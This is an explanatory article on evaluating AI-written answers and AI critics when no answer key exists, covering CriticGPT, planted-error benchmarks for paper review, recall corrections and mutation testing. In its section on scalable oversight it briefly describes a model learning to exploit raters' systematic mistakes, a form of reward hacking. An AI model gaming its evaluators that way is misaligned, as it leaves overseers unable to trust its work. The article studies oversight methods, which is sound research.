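# Checking AI answers and critiques when no ground truth is available

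## What does it take to check an answer when nobody has the answer key?

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and research reports, and people use other models to look for mistakes in that work. People usually test a model by comparing its output with a list of correct answers. For much of this newer work, no such list exists, and few people could write one. Anyone checking whether an answer or a criticism of it is correct then has to find other evidence.

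How hard it is to check an answer without an answer key depends on the task. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit (896-bit) number. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and as Scientific American explains, anyone who recovers the primes can read messages encrypted with that number. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, a GPU-year being the work one graphics processor does in a year. Nobody had published the factors before, so there was no answer key, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both primes, each 135 digits long, and any laptop can multiply them in an instant. A reader can even check the last three digits by hand, since the primes end in 919 and 489,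 and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no such shortcut. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, brought in 30 expert referees in June 2026 to grade 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees on each. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that referees repeatedly complained that the proofs gave great detail on routine parts and too little on the hardest steps, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A referee can catch these problems only by working through the hard steps and checking the cited papers.

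Confident writing doesn't help a checker either. Scientific American reports that when the First Proof team tested models on an earlier set of ten problems, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. Companies also misjudge their own models' proofs. OpenAI writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it at first believed its proof of the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians analysed it.

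Research reports are hard to check partly because they make so many claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that one report can contain hundreds of claims, and that checking a single one can take hours. Looking up the cited source is not enough, because the source may be outdated or one-sided, and some claims combine several papers without citing any.

### Ground truth and answer keys

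*Ground truth* means the correct answer or, for a flawed piece of work, the full set of its real errors, whether or not anyone knows it. An *answer key* is the set of labels someone recorded for scoring results on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless in school arithmetic but does a good deal of harm when the task is checking AI answers and critiques.

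Sometimes nobody knows the ground truth. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that in November 2026 AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP≠VNP, a related statement about algebra that computer scientists have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the main question. P versus NP itself was still open in early December. If a model produces a proof of it tomorrow, no one will have a known solution to compare it with, so people will have to judge the proof by its argument alone.

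More often, the truth can be established, but doing so takes too much work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators grade each of the 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. The work took more than 500 hours, at least two and a half hours per solution, even though the annotators had the official solutions beside them. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes an answer key as research done in advance, which makes it possible to check a final answer in seconds. The annotators' grades are that kind of research, and each new set of hard problems requires more of it.

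Qualified people also sometimes disagree after checking an answer. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system appeared to solve six of the ten problems in First Proof's earlier round, but the experts who read its proofs disagreed about whether to accept one of the six. More time may settle such a dispute if it is about a gap that someone can fill, but it may not if the experts differ over how much detail a proof needs or which evidence counts. An answer key with a single label per item records only one side of the dispute.

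An answer key can be wrong even when nobody disputes it. Huang and colleagues treat the recorded label and the true label as separate quantities, and they tested how much the two can differ. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on the specialists' own subjects. The researchers hid some claims among these that they already knew to be true or false, and they had inserted an error into most of the hidden claims. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so an answer key made from their judgments would have been wrong on roughly two in five claims of that kind. The researchers designed the hidden claims to be deceptive, so the error rate for a whole report could well be lower.

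A faulty key also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose 10 of the 100 labels in a key are wrong. A model that labels every claim correctly scores 90, while a model that makes only the same 10 mistakes as the annotators scores 100.

### Judging an answer and judging a critique

A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with an answer, and a *critic* is the model or person that writes it. A critique usually contains several *findings*, each of which is a claim that the answer has a particular error. A *verifier* is a model that judges whether the answer is correct, with or without giving reasons.

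Judging a critic's finding can take much less work than judging the whole answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50-page proof in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*. A person who cannot confirm that the whole proof is valid may still be able to check whether one step follows from the one before it, once a critic has pointed to that step. Marro and colleagues call the evidence for an error that can be checked this way a *witness*. Examples include a counterexample to a claimed lemma and a test that a program fails. A witness is useful because the person checking it needs only a short excerpt of the answer. They concede that some fields do not supply witnesses, for instance those where quality is a matter of taste.

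If a witness holds up, the answer is wrong. If no critic produces one, the answer may still be wrong, because other critics, or the same ones with more time or skill, might have found one.

The same lopsidedness appears in the two standard measures of a critic. Suppose a proof contains four real errors and a critic reports five findings. Three are true, each about a different error, and the other two are *false alarms*, reports of an error where there is none. *Precision* is the share of the critic's findings that are true, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that the critic found, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. If two of the true findings described the same error, precision would still be 60%, but recall would drop to 2 out of 4, or 50%, because recall counts each error only once.

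Suppose a critique of a proof lists five errors, and three of them are real. A qualified reader can work out its precision by checking each finding. Recall also depends on how many errors the proof contains, which the critique doesn't show. If the proof contains four errors, recall is 75%, but it would be 50% with six errors and 100% with three. Checking the five findings, however carefully, doesn't reveal which figure is right. Someone has to know every error in the proof, and finding them all is the laborious job that the critic was supposed to spare people.

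Precision alone is a poor measure of a critic, because a critic can raise it by saying less. If an answer has four errors and the critic correctly reports only the one it is surest of, it scores 100% for precision but 25% for recall. A critic that objects to every line catches all four errors but hides them among false objections. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They asked paid reviewers to rate how comprehensive a critique was and whether it caught a particular bug, and they liken both ratings to recall. Longer critiques tended to rate higher on both, but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks.

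### The hypothesis that checking is easier than producing

Checking answers without an answer key became a pressing problem because of how companies train their models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. McAleese and colleagues say this works because people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an output than to produce an ideal one. Someone who could not write a program may still be able to tell which of two programs runs properly.

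The method is then only as good as the raters. If they cannot tell a correct proof from a merely plausible one, training rewards plausibility, and if their mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn to exploit it. The problem gets worse as models improve, because more of their remaining mistakes are ones that people overlook. Signs of this had appeared by 2024, when CriticGPT, a critic model that McAleese and colleagues trained, found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

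*Scalable oversight* is research into helping people supervise models whose work they could not assess unaided. Much of it relies on the hypothesis that finding a flaw is easier than producing flawless work, so that a weaker critic, or a person with a critic's help, can check a stronger model's work. This hypothesis is true for some tasks but not others.

The theoretical argument that checking is easier than solving rests on the amount of search that solving requires. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who has a checker can solve a problem by proposing candidates and testing each one, so solving is harder because of the number of candidates to get through. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, so nobody has proved that this gap exists in general, even for exact checks. When the check is only an approximate judgment of quality,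 choosing the candidate that looks best improves the average result but guarantees nothing about any single one. The literature also uses "generation-verification gap" loosely. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the computational gap from a factual one, such as the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list, which depends more on memory than on search.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes sudoku as slow to solve and quick to check, but it also discusses the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking means doing the addition again, and essays, which may take longer to fact-check than to write. A new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general reason why checking can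 be hard. When a question has many correct answers, a model needs to find only one of them, while a verifier has to judge any answer it receives, including those that are almost right. Proofs and reports are closer to this case than to sudoku, because there are many ways to write a good one.

Experiments with people give the hypothesis moderate support. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from five tasks, with 64 questions per task. Some participants answered directly. Others read two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a comparison, and chose an answer. Others did the same with two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% after comparing answers and 91% after comparing comparisons, while the time per question stayed at around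 15 minutes.

Some of that gain comes from having more people work on each question. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the last stage with a majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about the same total effort. In mathematics the vote reached 82%, so the last stage kept a clear lead. On civil-service exam questions the vote reached 83.6% and the last stage 85.9%, a difference of one or two questions out of 64. Another experiment used harder mathematics questions that an AI model had answered and critiqued. People's accuracy went from 69% to 70% over the same two stages of checking, then fell to 66% when they added a third. All of these questions had a short answer and a reliable key, so the results provide rather little evidence about checking a 50-page proof.

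Pandit and colleagues tested whether models are better at judging mathematical solutions than at producing them. They had three leading models of 2025 check their own olympiad solutions, then compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it judged correctly, using human grades as the standard. The models did better at judging than at solving on all but a few problems. This is a weaker result than it looks, because a verifier that approves every step agrees with the human graders on exactly the correct steps, so its judging score equals its solving score without any checking. Several of the weaker verifiers among the study's 29 models marked nearly every step as correct. These models also tended to be worse at solving hard mathematics, which led Pandit and colleagues to suggest that a verifier may need some ability to solve such problems before it can find mistakes in their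 solutions.

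## How are errors planted to test a critic?

Measuring a critic's recall requires a list of the errors it should find. Researchers usually get one by taking work that is probably sound and adding errors in known places. They then measure the share of these *planted errors* that the critic finds. This may differ from the critic's recall for all errors in the work, since the work may also contain errors nobody knows about.

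Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, give an example that serves to illustrate the procedure. A paper contains the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set is bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. The whole number line does not.)

1. Researchers choose a paper that is probably sound, often one that has passed peer review. If it already had a serious error, a critic might report that one and get no credit for it.
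2. They insert an error. Here they delete the words "on a compact set", which makes the theorem false, since f(x) = x is continuous on the whole number line but grows forever.
3. They record the original text, the altered text and the reason the new version is wrong.
4. They confirm that it really is an error, and that a reader could recognise it from the paper.
5. They give the altered paper to one or more critics and collect the critiques.
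6. They decide whether any finding matches the record. A finding that the theorem needs a compact set counts, but a complaint about the notation in the same sentence does not.

Most of the difficulty lies in confirming the errors and judging the matches.

### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues used planted errors both to train CriticGPT and to test it. They hired contractors who also rated ChatGPT's answers and who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors could also run a critic model on the altered code, and were asked to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both researchers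 and critics.

McAleese and colleagues saw several problems with having contractors compare critiques of unaltered code. Style affects which critique people prefer. A contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, or may not notice a serious bug that a critique leaves out. Many answers also contain no serious bug. With a known bug, contractors can check whether a critique includes it. This seems to have helped, since they agreed with each other more often about that than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse in automated evaluations.

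The main measure was *critique-bug inclusion*. A contractor read the description of the bug, then rated each critique from 1 (definitely missed the bug) to 7 (definitely included it). Contractors saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them. In the evaluation, no contractor rated their own critique. They also gave separate ratings for comprehensiveness, nitpicks, invented bugs and overall quality.

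McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two sets of code, one with bugs that contractors had inserted and one with "human-detected" bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot. The human-detected bugs were natural errors, but they were easier to spot, since a person had already caught each one.

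CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when writing critiques themselves, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors reviewing the critiques preferred the models' to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to the difficulty of some bugs and to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries. They also say that some people could surely beat the models, so the comparison is only with typical paid reviewers.

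On the human-detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. This figure comes from the overall quality rating and is not a detection rate, though people sometimes quote it as one. CriticGPT could win a comparison even if both critiques found the bug or neither did.

To control the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs, McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure. It makes the critic quote a further passage of the code and comment on it, several times over, and produces 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

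R + λh,

where R is a reward model's prediction of how highly contractors would rate the critique, h is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how much length is worth. Suppose a fifth comment lowers R by 0.3. With λ at 0.2 the procedure prefers the shorter critique, and with λ at 0.4 the longer one. Raising λ therefore buys comprehensiveness with more false alarms, and no retraining is needed. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for producing training data.

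Adding people improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false alarms. In the human-plus-critic teams, a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of contractors working alone, so the contractors on the teams failed to remove some of the critic's false alarms.

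The errors CriticGPT found in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" came from a separate experiment, mostly on tasks other than code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many of these answers. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

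That gap is large, but not all of it reflects how much a critique helps a reviewer. The 24% is a share of answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. CriticGPT may have helped partly by picking out the answers that most needed a second look. A persuasive critique could also have led some contractors to mark down a good answer, and there was no answer key to rule this out.

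McAleese and colleagues did know which answers were correct in some experiments, which used hard problems from programming competitions and tests to check the solutions. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find ones that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

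### Planting errors in scientific papers

Paying people to insert bugs is slow, so later researchers have mostly used language models instead. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use them to plant errors in research papers. One is the June 2026 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, and another is FLAWS (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of contradictions, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to test the AI reviewer of a large conference.

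| Benchmark | Planted errors | Best recall | Human check of a sample of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713, each in its own copy of a paper | 39.1%, with up to ten guesses | 57 of 58 valid |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783, from 120 papers | 63.9% | 22 of 35 accepted by both inspectors |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3,365, from 74 papers | 71.6%, on 24 of the papers | 33 of 40 valid |
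| Teo and colleagues | 1,164, from 257 papers | over 70% for contradictions of a main claim | 50 rated, but only for natural wording |

At AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviewer used GPT-5 in several stages, each looking for a different kind of weakness, and then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points above the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also judged them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The survey couldn't measure how many errors the reviews missed, so Biswas and colleagues also planted errors.

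These projects use quite different methods to decide where to put an error. Xi and colleagues had a model list a paper's key claims and insert one error to undermine each, changing several passages if needed to keep the paper coherent. Biswas and colleagues asked for five kinds of flaws, concerning the paper's story (its problem and claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Nguyen and colleagues used a program to find suitable equations, proofs and paragraphs, then had a model choose among them and write the errors.

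Teo and colleagues first tried rewriting random passages, but some of the errors undermined a claim in the abstract while others changed a trivial detail of the set-up. They therefore had a model draw a graph of each paper, with claims, evidence and methods as nodes and links showing what supports what. A contradiction planted at a main claim has distance 0, one planted in the evidence directly supporting that claim has distance 1, and so on. Review systems generally caught fewer errors as the distance grew, which suggests that distance tracks how prominent an error is.

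### Confirming that a planted error is an error

A model told to insert an error may produce a typo, a change that makes no difference, or a statement that is unusual but not wrong. Automatic filters remove some of these. Nguyen and colleagues searched each paper for other passages about the altered quantity and gave them to a second model. They kept an edit if this model judged that the new text was well formed, that the paper or the altered text itself gave evidence for judging it, that the change conflicted with that evidence, and that it was more than a typo or a cosmetic change.

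One of the researchers then checked 40 of the surviving errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. Some of the failures were clumsy edits, such as one where the program replaced only part of a number and turned 5 × 10⁻⁶ into "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Spotting a misprint like this does little to test a critic's scientific judgment.

Biswas and colleagues used weaker automatic checks. They accepted an edit if the model had correctly quoted the text it was replacing and the altered paper still compiled into a readable document. Two people then independently inspected 35 of the flaws and judged whether a peer review should point them out. Both accepted 22, agreed that nine were too minor to mention, and disagreed about the other four. Six of the seven correctness flaws passed, but only three of the seven in each of the presentation and significance categories did.

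The full AAAI-26 reviewer found 500 of the 783 flaws, or 63.9%, against 42.9% for a single prompt to the model. If the 35 inspected flaws are typical, only about 492 of the 783 were errors that a review should catch, and the other 291 were minor or disputed. The reviewer's recall on the errors it should catch could then be anywhere from about 42%, if it found all 291 of the others and only 209 of these, to 100%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure can't be worked out from the overall score. The 76.4% result for correctness flaws is easier to trust because most of the inspected ones passed.

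Annotators accepted 57 of the 58 FLAWS errors they checked. That makes FLAWS look much cleaner than the AAAI-26 flaws, but its annotators answered an easier question. They were asked whether each error was a legitimate scientific error, while the AAAI-26 inspectors were asked whether the flaw was worth including in a review, and not every real error is.

Xi and colleagues also removed errors that were too easy. After a model inserted an error, a fresh copy of the same model tried to find it, and the researchers discarded any error the copy found. This filter and an earlier check for easy errors left 39% of the errors that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and only 7% of GPT-5's. The best recall, GPT-5's 39.1%, was therefore measured on errors selected for being hard to find, so it does not mean that models in 2025 missed three in five errors of this general kind. The filter also puts a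 model at a disadvantage on its own errors. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini had inserted but 30.9% of its own, although other models also did worse on GPT-5's errors. Xi and colleagues excluded each model's results on its own errors when they ranked the models.

### Deciding whether a finding matches

With hundreds or thousands of planted errors, nobody wants to read every critique, so a program or a scoring model decides which findings match. Xi and colleagues look only at location. A critic returns up to ten passages that it thinks contain errors, and succeeds if one of them is close enough to a passage affected by the planted error. They measure closeness as

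similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) ÷ (length of the longer passage).

If the passages are 20 and 25 words long and ten edits turn one into the other, the similarity is 1 − 10/25 = 0.6, above their threshold of 0.5. They also compare parts of the passages, so that a critic isn't penalised for quoting an extra sentence, and accept a match if a scoring model classifies the passages as corresponding. The critic doesn't have to explain the error, so it gets credit for pointing to the right sentence even if it has misidentified the problem.

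Nguyen and colleagues check both the location and the explanation of each reported error. The passage quoted in a comment must overlap the altered text by at least 75%. A scoring model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation fits the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a match. Varying the overlap threshold between 60% and 90% on a sample of 58 errors changed the number found by at most one. Biswas and colleagues require the review to identify the specific error, with an excerpt from the review as evidence.

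The scoring model still has to determine whether a criticism matches the planted error. Teo and colleagues describe a paper whose method multiplies one term of an equation by an adjustable number, γ. They planted an error by removing γ from the equation and tested scoring models on critical notes about the unaltered paper, so the notes could not have identified this error. According to the notes, using a single γ was arbitrary. GPT-4.1 counted this as a match because the criticism and the planted error both concerned γ. OpenAI's o3 correctly rejected the match, explaining that the criticism assumed γ was in the equation. Teo and colleagues chose o3 as their scoring model partly because of cases like this.

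Recall also depends on how many findings a critic may report. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, a typical altered paper contains 15 or more planted errors. The commercial system Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors in the 24-paper comparison, but it reports only its five to ten most important comments, so it could not have found them all. The leading system, OpenAIReview (from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, not OpenAI), reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary, and reports many more comments. With GPT-5.5 it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. It found over 80% of false claims and experimental flaws but only 47.3% of small changes to equations.

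Pooling the findings of six models in the same system raised recall to 83.3%, so the models were missing partly different errors. Pooling helps if the aim is to miss as few errors as possible, but a reader would also have to deal with the false alarms from all six models. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision, because a finding about an unaltered passage could be either a false alarm or a genuine error in the original text.

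Teo and colleagues also gave their system several chances, counting a contradiction as found if any of the system's four reviews of the paper caught it. The system found about four times as many contradictions of a main claim as the next best system. But it ran on a Claude model, while the competing systems ran on OpenAI models. Giving one of those systems the same Claude model closed a considerable part of the gap.

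### Correcting for the scoring model's mistakes

A scoring model can overlook a real match or accept a false one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real matches it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of false matches it rejects. If both are known, researchers can use them to correct the recall calculated from the model's scores. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

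The observed recall has two parts. One comes from errors that the critic found and the scoring model accepted, and the other from errors that the critic missed and the scoring model credited anyway:

observed = sensitivity × true recall + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true recall).

Solving for the true recall gives

true recall = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Teo and colleagues measured both quantities for o3. On 50 selected reviews that had caught the planted contradiction, o3 correctly marked it as caught 86.8% of the time. On reviews of 26 unaltered papers, where the right answer was always "no", it was correct 99.9% of the time. If a critic's observed recall with this scoring model is 60%, its true recall is (0.600 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.868 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.599 ÷ 0.867, or about 69%. Out of 1,000 planted errors, the critic would have found about 691. The scoring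 model would accept about 600 of those and wrongly reject 91, and it would almost never credit the critic with an error it had missed.

The 69% is uncertain because the sensitivity was estimated from only 50 reviews, all from one review system. The corrected recall would be 75% if the true sensitivity were 80%, and 63% if it were 95%. The specificity may also be slightly too high, because reviews of unaltered papers are less likely to mention anything resembling the planted error. On the longer critical notes, which cover more of each paper, o3's specificity was 97.4%. The formula also doesn't apply directly to the figure of over 70% for main claims, because there the scoring model had four reviews of each paper in which it could find a match or wrongly report one.

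The correction can also lower a score. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues compared their matching rule with 253 judgments on which two human annotators agreed. The rule accepted 62 of the 63 errors that the critics had found, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and rejected 184 of the 190 they had missed, a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for these rates lowers GPT-5's recall from 39.1% to about 38%. Biswas and colleagues had two people check 40 of their scoring model's verdicts, and both agreed with all but one. They don't say how many of the 40 were matches, so we can't calculate the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct their 63.9%.

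## Do critics that find planted errors also find real ones?

A critic's recall on planted errors is a good estimate of its recall on natural ones only if the two are about equally easy to find. Software engineers make the same assumption when they use *error seeding* to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. They add a known number of bugs, let testers look for bugs of any kind, and assume that the testers found the same share of the original bugs as of the added ones. Simon Fraser University's course notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* describe the calculation and state this assumption.

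### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in a manuscript, and a critic finds 16 of them along with 12 natural errors. It has found 80% of the planted errors. If it has also found 80% of the natural ones, then

natural errors = natural errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15,

and three remain in the manuscript. But if natural errors are harder and the critic catches only 40% of them, there are 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30, and 18 remain. The critic reports the same 16 planted and 12 natural errors in both cases, so its results can't reveal which estimate is right.

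Chance adds some uncertainty even if the assumption holds. A critic that finds 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a long-run detection rate from 58% to 92%, which would put the number of natural errors between 13 and 21. Planting more errors narrows these ranges but doesn't correct for any difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a direct test of error seeding. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before failing. Some planted errors and some natural ones were very hard to find, which the experimenters took as support for the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.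 This is fairly weak support, since two sets of errors can both include very hard ones and still differ a lot on average. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, so planting the same types of error that occur naturally doesn't guarantee that they will be as hard to find.

The experiment also contradicted the assumption that errors don't affect each other, because a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) studied such interactions by having language models add bugs to programs that already contained human ones. In a small trial, a model repaired these programs less often than programs with only human or only model-written bugs. The bugs needn't have interacted to cause this, because a repair counted as a success only if the program passed all its tests, and the mixed programs had more bugs to fix. If the model had a 50%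 chance of fixing each of two unrelated bugs, it would fix both 25% of the time.

### Evidence from mutation testing

Software researchers have the most experience with artificial errors, which they use to judge how good a set of tests is. In *mutation testing*, a program makes many copies of some code, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" in place of a "greater than". Researchers assume that tests that detect more mutants also detect more real bugs.

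*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined this using 230,000 mutants, which are small planted errors, and 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, it compared two sets of tests that differed by a single test, one that missed the bug and one that caught it. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the set that caught the bug should also detect more mutants. It did so for 73% of the bugs. In a separate analysis of automatically generated tests, those that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real bug. Detecting the bug was more strongly related to detecting mutants than to *statement coverage*, the share of the program's statements that the tests run.

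Just and colleagues examined the other 95 bugs by hand. They thought improving the existing kinds of mutation would deal with 25 of them, for instance by also swapping two inputs to a function, and new kinds would deal with seven more. They could think of no suitable kind of mutation for the remaining 63, which were more than one in six of all the bugs. They concluded that results from mutants do not generalise to bugs like these.

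Artificial bugs are not always easier to find than real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resembled real bugs, but that hand-planted bugs seemed harder to detect. The bugs that contractors inserted to test CriticGPT also seemed harder to detect than real ones.

These studies are about tests rather than critics, but they suggest that planted errors are more useful for ranking critics than for predicting their recall. If critic A finds many more planted errors than critic B, it probably finds more natural ones too. But a critic that finds 70% of planted errors may not find 70% of natural ones.

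### How the mix of errors changes a score

Even the ranking can be wrong if the planted errors are of different types from the natural ones. A critic's overall recall is the average of its recall on each type of error, weighted by how common that type is. Suppose a critic finds 95% of slips, such as a dropped minus sign, but only 40% of missing assumptions. On a benchmark where 80% of the errors are slips and 20% are missing assumptions, its recall is

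0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

In real papers where 30% of the errors are slips and 70% are missing assumptions, its recall is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%.

The critic finds each type of error at the same rate on the benchmark as on the real papers. A second critic that finds 70% of each type would score lower than the first on the benchmark (70% to 84%) but higher on the real papers (70% to 56.5%).

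Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting recall separately for each type of error, so that readers can weight the results by how common each type is in their own field. But readers then need to know those frequencies, and planted errors can't show them, because the researchers chose which types to plant. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses only two types, wrong calculations and wrong premises, to compare how well people spot errors in reasoning laid out in different formats. Natural errors are hard to control across formats, so planting errors was sensible for that comparison, but the results don't estimate how many errors people would miss in ordinary model output.

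Artificial tasks can distort the mix of error types even when nobody plants the errors. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compares the errors models made when writing code for a synthetic benchmark with those they made in real software projects. On the benchmark, 72% of the errors were assertion errors, mostly meaning that the code ran but gave the wrong result. In the real projects, models more often used properties that an object didn't have or mixed up data types.

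A set of planted errors can also be too narrow even if each error looks realistic. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the kind of faulty code that beginners write. Two annotators judged 401 programs, about half by students and half by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. They took 84% of Claude's programs for student work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 versus 3.78 out of 5).

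But Claude's errors were less varied. Faulty conditions and boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one step early, made up 68% of Claude's errors and 37% of the students'. Another 28% of the students' programs, but only 7% of Claude's, fell into an "other" category, which included programs with several errors and programs that took the wrong approach altogether. This difference is partly because Claude was instructed to put exactly one error in each program. A critic that caught 90% of condition and boundary errors and 50% of everything else would find 77% of Claude's errors but only 65% of the students'. Checking whether each planted error looks natural, as Teo and colleagues did for the wording of 50 of theirs, can't show whether the planted errors are as varied as real ones.

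### Testing critics on natural errors

Another approach is to test critics on errors that nobody planted. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of solutions and arguments on hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts labelled or checked the flaws. Some of the flaws are natural, and the researchers asked a model to produce the others. The conference version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gives results for newer models. The table shows how often the best model for each dataset identified the same flaw as the experts.

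| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical exam questions | 80.4% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics and science) | GPT-4 added errors to experts' solutions, and the researchers revised them | 87.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts rewrote most of them | 69.1% |
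| CELS (law, Lojban, surgery) | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer to each question | 81.9%, 86.6%, 81.9% |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 added bugs to working programs | Not measured for the bugs themselves |

The score for purely natural flaws, 80.4%, falls between the scores for the two sets of planted flaws. This is some evidence that planted flaws aren't always much easier to find, but it isn't strong, because the natural and planted flaws come from different subjects and the researchers picked medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. The low score on GPQA Diamond Plus may partly reflect how hard its experts tried to hide the flaws, since the researchers had asked for errors that could fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. Recchia and colleagues also concede that planting flaws is somewhat artificial, and that the types of flaws may differ from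 those a deceptive model would produce.

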